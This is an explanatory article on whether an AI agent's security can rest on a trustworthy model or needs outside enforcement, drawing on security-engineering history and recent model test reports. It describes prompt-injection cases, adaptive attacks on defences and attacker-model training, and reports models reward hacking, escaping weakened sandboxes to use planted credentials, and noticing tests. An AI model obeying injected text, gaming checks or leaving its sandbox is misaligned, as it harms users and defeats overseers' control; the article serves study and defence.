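# Trustworthy AI models or external enforcement: can a model's trustworthiness be verified and relied on for security?

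## What does it mean to rely on an AI model for security?

An AI assistant that can read a user's email and send money might receive an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but carries a thief's account number. The model inside the assistant might not make the payment because its developer trained it to be careful, or something outside the model could block the transfer. Training a model to behave well is a model-level defence, while limits that other components place on what the model can reach or do are external enforcement. Most real products use some of both, and researchers disagree about which of them a system's security should rest on.

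The assistant is an agent, a model connected to tools so that its outputs become actions such as sending mail or running code. The definition isn't fully settled. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, responded with a looser description of agents as systems that can determine what actions to take and then take them. The difference hardly matters for security, because under either definition someone who manipulates an agent can get it to take a bad action, whereas a manipulated chatbot only gives a bad answer.

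The best-known manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never execute the data. David C doubts that language models will ever allow such a clean fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data.

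### What counts as secure

A security property is a statement about what a system will never allow, meant to hold against an adversary who searches for exceptions. An example is "No money goes to an account the user has not approved." A statement such as "The assistant pays the right account 99.9 percent of the time" doesn't qualify, because a thief can search for the one invoice in a thousand that gets the assistant to pay the wrong account, and then send it to everybody.

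*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to catch accidental corruption. A checksum doesn't stop an intelligent eavesdropper, who can alter the message and compute a new one. Stopping the eavesdropper takes a secret key. Similarly, ordinary tests of a model don't show whether it can withstand an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises until it works. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) is therefore not yet a security property.

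No system is secure against everything, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they can do, and what they want. For the payment assistant, the adversary might be a thief who wants money and can send the user any email but cannot break into the bank. The system also needs a security policy, a set of explicit rules about which actions and information flows it allows. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* gives a banking example in which credits and debits must balance in every transaction and two managers must authorise anything over a million dollars. A policy protects only what its rules cover, so a rule that limits payments to approved accounts would not stop the assistant from paying an approved supplier ten times over.

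### Four causes of a harmful action

The assistant could send money to the wrong place for four quite different reasons.

In outside manipulation, the attacker works entirely through what the model reads, as with the thief's email and its hidden instructions. The model and its training may be ordinary.

An AI agent can cause harm through an honest mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user meant only the emails that met both conditions, but the agent deleted everything that met either. The wording supports the agent's reading at least as well as the user's. The agent had permission to delete email and was pursuing the goal it had been given. Anthropic told NIST that existing security frameworks have no category for this kind of error, because they are based on the assumption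 that harm comes from an intruder or from a person deliberately misusing the system.

Training may also leave a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or following the literal instructions for a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. NIST lists this as a risk even when nobody has compromised the model.

Tampering happens before the model reaches the user. Someone poisons the training data or alters the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. This can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the second volume of a 1972 Air Force study, James Anderson warned of similar trap doors in software, which a unique string of input characters would activate.

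The causes matter because a remedy for one may not help with another. A model that ignores every injected instruction can still misread its user, and a well-meaning model can have a backdoor its developer doesn't know about. An outside check on payments works the same way whatever the cause, but only if the policy forbids the payment. In the email case, the policy probably wouldn't forbid the deletion, because the user had allowed the agent to delete email.

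### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, calling a component trusted is closer to a warning than to praise. Ross Anderson's chapter adopts the definitions of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on that person's conduct, but not trustworthy.

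A model is trustworthy if it will behave as the people relying on it need, including under attack and when nobody is watching. Whether a model is trusted depends on how engineers built the system, not on whether the model is trustworthy. If the payment assistant can send any sum to any account and nothing else checks the transfer, the model is trusted, whether or not anyone decided that it should be.

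A system's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because every part can fail. With no outside check, the payment assistant's trusted computing base includes the whole model. If a payment gateway refuses unapproved accounts, the gateway, its list of accounts and the computer it runs on replace the model in the base, but only for the property that payments go to approved accounts. External enforcement still relies on trusted parts, but people may find them easier to check than the model.

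### The reference monitor

The usual test for a component that enforces a policy comes from the US Air Force. By 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and many of those people wrote and ran their own programs. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported an expert panel's work on how to stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it.

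The panel set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter it doesn't need to get past it. The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. Finally, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

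James Anderson's report then applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system in commercial use at the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not always apply, because most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the check itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. It also failed the condition on tampering, since penetration teams had already broken in.

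A large neural network does not obviously do better. Suppose the payment assistant's only safeguard is a line in its prompt forbidding payments to new accounts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, explains why such a rule is not tamperproof. The rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted email, so the email can override it, however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained. This counts as tampering with the check, even though the weights stay the same, because the email changes what the model does with the rule.

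A model does little better on the second condition. Ordinary software can force every transfer through a check, while an instruction in a prompt takes effect only if the model's computation gives it enough weight. An engineer could satisfy the condition by routing every transfer to a second model for a verdict, but then the routing software would be ensuring that every transfer is checked, and an attacker's text might still sway the second model's verdict.

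On the third condition, The Next Web's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* contrasts a model's billions of opaque parameters with an enforcement program small enough to audit. A network is also hard to audit because nobody wrote its weights to a specification. A reviewer of GCOS could at least ask whether each instruction did what its programmers intended. If someone found a way to analyse a large network completely, the network would satisfy the reason behind the condition, if not the wording.

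Giving a model a list of prohibitions and relying on it to obey them makes the untrusted component its own reference monitor, as *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) puts it. Monitors built for agents, such as the one in *Kairos* (2026), leave the model outside the trusted computing base.

### The confused deputy

A component can also break security without any bad aim or any defect in its own code. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable form, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to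 write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the system, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. The remedy was to give the compiler a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would write debugging output using a token supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a token for it.

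The payment assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's authority to spend money, and it reads text from strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because Hardy's compiler could be repaired but a language model perhaps cannot be, since it takes in everything as one stream of text. Even an assistant that is entirely loyal to its user might therefore pay the thief, because it could mistake the thief's words for the user's.

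### Friends and services

Talk of trustworthy models also carries over expectations from human relationships. *AI and Trust*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), distinguishes two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is a general reliance on a friend's character, supported by morals and reputation. Social trust is reliance on strangers and institutions to behave predictably, and it rests on laws and security technologies. A person can ask a friend to carry a package across town or pay a delivery company to do it. Either may deliver the package, but only the company can provide that service to the whole world.

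Schneier argues that people already mistake corporations for friends when they are only services, and will make this mistake more often with AI because it converses in natural language and will know them intimately. An assistant that seems like a friend may be working for the company that owns it, for example by recommending a hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation. In his view, society needs social trust in AI, and laws must supply part of that trust by regulating the companies that build and control the systems.

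Schneier wants AI whose values and goals people understand, which is a demand on the model itself. So he isn't arguing only for external enforcement, even if we treat training as the counterpart of morals and outside limits as the counterpart of law. The comparison with friends has another weakness. Character is a poor basis for dealing with strangers partly because it differs from one stranger to the next, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so what users or attackers learn about one copy applies to the others.

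### Two positions and two questions

The case for working on the model is that much of the harm originates there. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. If that is right, training should supply good values, knowledge and wisdom. Outside rules can't easily do this. A payment gateway can check an account number against a list, but it can't check whether the user really ordered the goods, and the agent that deleted too much email broke no rule. Having a person approve every step instead would remove much of the point of having an agent. Anthropic does not offer training as a complete answer, and its reply to NIST also recommends sandboxes and tight permissions.

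The case for external enforcement starts from the fact that attackers have repeatedly got past model-level defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security organisations, argues that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats any program it runs, as something that might do anything. It accepts that better models reduce the load on other defences, but says that security must not rest on them alone and that the argument for a system's security should still hold if someone swaps in a different model. The paper also concedes a large gap, because enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted, and how to verify that remains an open problem.

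The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since both would train the model and limit what it can do. They disagree about whether a security argument may ever depend on the claim that the model will not do something, and so whether the model may be part of the trusted computing base.

Relying on an AI model for security raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the model is trustworthy, which is a fact about the model. The second is whether anyone can know that it is, which depends on the available evidence and the methods for gathering it. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. If a bank relied on a trustworthy model that nobody had good assurance of, it would be safe by luck.

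The 1972 panel had already seen that assurance is hard to get from testing. It noted that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the system's security is still unknown. Testing a model is harder still because the model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well for that reason may not do so in actual use. Developers therefore also run alignment audits, which are structured searches for harmful aims or habits using a model's behaviour, internals or training data. Anthropic told NIST that, as of March 2026, the field had no agreed way to measure how much agent security was improving. A payment assistant that has handled ten thousand invoices correctly may be trustworthy, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger was not in any of them.

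## How are models trained and selected to be trustworthy?

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage nothing makes it favour the user over anyone else. Given a conversation in which a thief's email asks for a payment, it continues with whatever usually follows such an email, quite likely a polite confirmation of the transfer. If the payment assistant tends to refuse to pay the thief, that is because further training has adjusted its weights to make some responses more likely and others less. The developer then tests the resulting models, keeps some and discards the rest.

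### Preferences and written principles

In one common method, human raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores responses. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores, so if A scores two points higher, there is an 88 percent chance that the rater picks it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then changes the main model's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because optimising hard for high scores produces responses that the reward model overrates.

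Suppose raters consistently prefer transcripts in which the assistant asks before paying an unfamiliar account. After training, the assistant will usually ask in similar conversations. But the raters may never have seen a case where one digit of a regular supplier's account number has changed, so whether the assistant asks then depends on how it generalises. Raters also can't penalise mistakes they don't notice, so if a forged invoice fooled them, they would mark the payment as correct.

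Developers can rely less on human raters by using written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, the model drafts a response, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten responses. The model then compares pairs of responses against the principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ones used to train the reward model. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers.

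With a constitution, developers can produce far more training examples, and outsiders can read the principles and object to them. But the constitution affects the model's weights only through the examples developers generate with it. The model will therefore apply a principle like "protect the user's money" to a new kind of fraud only if what it learned from those examples extends to that fraud.

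### Ranking instructions by source

An agent's input mixes text from the developer, the user and strangers, so developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. It typically puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in an email, a web page or a tool's output. Some training examples contain deliberate conflicts. For example, the developer's message might limit payments to approved accounts while an email orders a payment to a different one, and the training rewards responses that follow the developer. Other examples contain no conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every request that mentions money. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's test report on GPT-5.6 describes direct prompt injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions.

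This training makes the model give more weight to the source of an instruction, but it doesn't give the network separate channels for commands and data, as databases have. It also leaves some cases unresolved. A user who says "pay the invoices in my inbox" has asked the assistant to let strangers' documents determine the amounts and the accounts, and a rule that user instructions take priority over emails doesn't determine which parts of an invoice the user meant to accept. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to a defence that gives untrusted input its own role, because someone must first identify the hostile text, which is the original problem, and because the defence did worse in deployment than no defence.

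### Training against an attacker

All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the difficult cases. Adversarial training uses a second model to find many of them by searching for inputs that make the first model fail, which the developer can then use for training. An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, addressed this by also rewarding attacks that differed from the attacker's earlier ones.

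OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs that follow the text-prediction stage. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, alongside various defender models in simulated tasks. Each simulation specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns reward when an attack works. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning reward and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

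After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a model it sells. It keeps GPT-Red separate from its products because a model this good at attacking would be useful to criminals. In scenarios unlike those it was trained on, GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 84 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

The procedure changes how a model responds to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red found. OpenAI hopes that a wide enough range of attacks produces general resistance, but nothing guarantees this, and undiscovered attacks contribute nothing to the training. The procedure also does little to prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, as when the agent deleted too much email.

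### How well trained caution generalises

Some evidence suggests that models learn to recognize things that sound harmful better than they learn to recognize harm itself. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can keep trying a safe method that keeps failing, or switch to a harmful tool that works. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", raised the misuse rate from 15.8 to 59.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 12.2 to 47.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, even though the models had information that both versions of the tool did the same damage. This result is hard to explain if training had given the models a general aversion to causing harm, though models released after 2025 may do better.

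Li and Zhao report a similar result for open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with extra training against prompt injection. A single word associated with attacks made the models refuse up to 50 percent more harmless requests. Yet when a planted request to delete a user's account contained none of the usual warning words, one of these models carried it out, while the same model without the extra training refused. Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the harm depends on what the user authorized, which the model can't determine from the text it reads.

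### Three points of selection

Training produces more than one candidate model. Developers save copies at intervals, try different mixtures of data and start again when a run goes wrong, then choose among the results partly by testing them. The choice can matter even within a single run. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, used resources outside its sandbox less as reinforcement learning progressed. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A copy from early in that run would presumably have been less safe to trust with payments.

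The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms. Fable went to the general public with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos went to vetted users with looser ones. Anthropic released the model despite raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims the developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The card attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

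Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument behind such estimates. It claims that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, a look at how the company trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment. From the second and third kinds of evidence alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The report also claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage if the judgement about the model were wrong, so the case for release doesn't rest on trustworthiness alone.

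Deciding whether a model is safe enough relies heavily on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's test report, says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a new risk threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. But he objects that nobody has said what result would have counted as crossing the biology threshold. Without a stated criterion, a developer that wanted to release a model could always conclude that the latest result fell just short.

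Customers choose a model last and with the least information, most of which comes from the developers' own tests. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker to give them an independent source. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

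Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check and they find a way to pass without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the company wants cheating rates very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 such chances in a week, the best model would cheat about once and the worst about 63 times. Ordinary work may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, and the models differ in more than their safety training, but customers would be wrong to ignore such a large gap.

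These scores have limits, though. Running the same 25 scenarios many times gives a precise rate for those scenarios but is weak evidence of how a model would behave in others. The ranking also depends on which risk the customer is worried about, since Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection. The scores also depend on how well cheating is detected. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search transcripts for actions that go outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A model that cheated in ways the monitor couldn't recognise would get a better score than it should.

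### When developers train against the test

How strongly passing a test indicates that a model is trustworthy depends on how the model came to pass it. Suppose 10 percent of candidate models are untrustworthy, and a test fails 80 percent of those and passes 95 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are untrustworthy, and 20 of them pass. Of the 900 trustworthy ones, 855 pass. So 875 models pass, and 20 of them are untrustworthy. The test works well here, since it reduces the untrustworthy share from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent.

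Now suppose the developer trains the candidates against this test, and afterwards it catches only 20 percent of the untrustworthy ones. Then 80 untrustworthy models pass along with the same 855 trustworthy ones, so about 8.6 percent of the models that pass are untrustworthy. That is hardly better than picking a candidate at random. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises from 87.5 to 93.5 percent, which the developer could easily mistake for progress.

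Training against a test can also make models more trustworthy, which the example leaves out by holding the share of untrustworthy candidates at 10 percent. But the improvement has to be large to make up for the test catching fewer untrustworthy models. With a catch rate of 20 percent, the share of untrustworthy candidates would have to fall to about 2.7 percent for a model that passes to be as likely to be trustworthy as it was originally.

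This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. Selection alone can make a test less reliable, even if no model is trained on it. For example, a developer might adjust an untrustworthy model each time it fails and stop at the first pass. If every version remains untrustworthy and has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

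So developers need tests that they keep out of training, use sparingly, and design to miss different models. In the original example, a second test of the same accuracy would cut the untrustworthy share to about 0.5 percent if its misses were unrelated to those of the first, but it would add almost nothing if it missed exactly the same models. GPT-5.6's results show how hard it is to keep training and testing apart. OpenAI measured the model's resistance in scenarios held out from training, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training attacks. The failure rate of 0.05 percent on direct attacks is therefore good evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers.

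### Claude models in a weakened sandbox

Successive versions of Claude show how much a developer can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could complete only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

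*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds such a test, called Siren. It gives a model a routine job in a flawed sandbox and leaves something outside that would help with the job. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the design in more detail. The 26 sandboxes range from light separation to full virtual machines. Each has an easily found flaw, because the researchers wanted to test a model's willingness to leave rather than its ability. The bait is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The prompts may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but none gives permission to leave, and AI judges threw out any that seemed to. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no real harm.

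Siren counts looking outside separately from misusing what is there. The four newest models still looked or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They used the bait in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed much less often, at 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests without its products' usual safeguards, so the difference comes from the models themselves. Mythos 5.2 is also the company's best model at finding security flaws, so lost skill doesn't explain the difference.

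The reason the newer models behave better is less clear. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Anthropic had added training against crossing boundaries, in example conversations and some reinforcement learning, and O'Rahilly thinks this could be a main reason. But Infobae reports that the company says this training isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result. The newer models also suspected more often that they were in a test, and Anthropic can't tell how much of their restraint comes from that. It warns that the rates don't estimate how often escapes happen in real use. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment and uses the results to decide what to fix. If it makes those fixes by training on similar scenarios, Siren will become a weaker test.

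The researchers also added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, including a rule to stop and say so if the task needed access the model didn't have. Models then left the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. This bears on Li and Zhao's claim that the model never sees what it has authority to do, since the text can include that information and a model can act on it. Clubic reports that, with the rules in place, the newest models left the sandbox in roughly 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

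### Judgement where no rule applies

The best argument for working on the model is that it can apply its judgement in situations nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose an approved supplier sends the payment assistant a genuine invoice for forty laptops, but the user's firm has only three employees. The account is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so a payment gateway would allow the payment. An assistant with good judgement would check with the user first, even if its developer had never foreseen such a case. The same model can also notice a strange hotel booking or a contract with a missing page. Someone writing external rules would have to anticipate each of these problems, for every tool the agent can use. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly favours judgement over strict rules for similar reasons, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

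The argument becomes stronger as models become more capable. Kaviani told Wired that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws in the systems around them, and that the important question will be whether they refrain from exploiting those flaws. If she is right, a model's judgement matters more as the barriers around it become easier to get through.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models, which think a choice through before acting, have better judgement. In the benchmark that Sehwag and Siegel describe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful option 79 percent of the time under pressure, slightly more often than Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model. A model can also think a choice through and still judge badly. In a typical Siren failure, an agent found a credential outside the sandbox, reasoned that its task allowed it to use the credential, and ran a command with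 it. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was putting its task ahead of security.

The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and another for checking whether a different model had already reported one. An operator who receives a report can repair the sandbox for every other agent that uses it. With both tools, the newest models went outside the sandbox in 1.1 to 10 percent of scenarios.

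## Can training make a model safe from manipulation?

Training has made the leading models much harder to manipulate than they were in 2025, but attackers still sometimes succeed. How much that matters depends largely on how many tries they get.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model resisted prompt injection better than its rivals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. Rates for other models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, were as high as 92 percent.

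### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred.

Gray Swan's figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts, probably because p varies between scenarios. If attacks worked 7.5 percent of the time in 63 percent of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average would still be 4.7 percent. But applying the formula to each group separately would give 34 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so this doesn't show that 37 percent of the scenarios are safe. A hundred attempts may also amount to only a few different ideas, and if a trick fails, a slight variation on it will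 probably fail too.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success by the 200th attempt, but the actual rate was 78.6 percent. Anthropic's later version of this test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6 percent is 11 out of 14. If the earlier version also had 14, the model resisted all 200 attempts in three of them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A single success rate for the model therefore doesn't show how much its resistance varies between the jobs people give it.

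The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. A real attacker can drop approaches that don't work and refine those that nearly do.

### Newer models on newer tests

By July 2026, Anthropic's test report for Claude Opus 5 showed a single attack succeeding 0.2 percent of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeding 2.0 percent of the time. These figures come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Its builders took the 1,130 attacks from a competition, choosing ones that worked on several models.

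Anthropic stopped reporting results on an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview in that benchmark succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and hardly more often with a hundred. OpenAI likewise says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. So the improvement is real, but a saturated test can't measure how much weakness remains.

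On the newer benchmark, 3.1 percent of single attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 variants, and 20.0 percent of attackers succeeded when given 15 attempts. One attempt on Sol was more likely to work than 15 on Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison, and the results make it look good, but the set-up doesn't obviously favour its models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards included.

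OpenAI's own tests rank its models differently from the Gray Swan results. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks through outside content succeeded on average 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, which makes Luna the safest of the three. In the Gray Swan results, Luna is the worst, at 43.9 percent within 15 attempts, against 30.4 percent for Terra. OpenAI averaged over attempts, while the Gray Swan figure counts attackers who succeed at least once, so a model with small weaknesses in many scenarios could do well on OpenAI's measure and badly on Gray Swan's. The two sets of attacks may also have found different weaknesses. Either way, a customer who saw only one set of results could pick the wrong model.

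According to figures OpenAI published in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of attacks typed directly into the conversation and 97.13 percent of attacks arriving through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol the same way, the failure rate fell between the two models by about four fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the main threat to the payment assistant, because the thief writes to it by email.

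The newest models can still be manipulated. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has breached. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one successful attack refutes a claim that a model can't be manipulated, whoever found it.

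### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks falls short because real attackers can use others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters for 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into breaking its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero.

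Some of the defences reworded the prompt, some retrained the model, some filtered its input, and some planted a hidden check that an attack would disturb. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with methods that use each failure to improve the next attempt, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition for human attackers. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The human attackers got past all of them, as SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* notes. Retraining the model offered no special protection.

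The original near-zero figures weren't necessarily wrong, but they mostly came from attacks that somebody had written without the defence in mind.

The attackers in this work had advantages that a thief might lack, such as many attempts and, for some methods, access to the model's internal calculations. They also attacked research defences, often on fairly small models, rather than the products of a company that spends heavily on adversarial training. The result may not hold for a thief attacking such a product.

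Anthropic cites the work as a reason not to rely on fixed lists, and tested Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their methods on the test scenarios. The table shows results for four Claude models, all of which reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
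|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

Later models have made successful attacks rarer and harder, but not impossible. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts had a success rate of around half a percent against Opus 5, far below the 90 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios.

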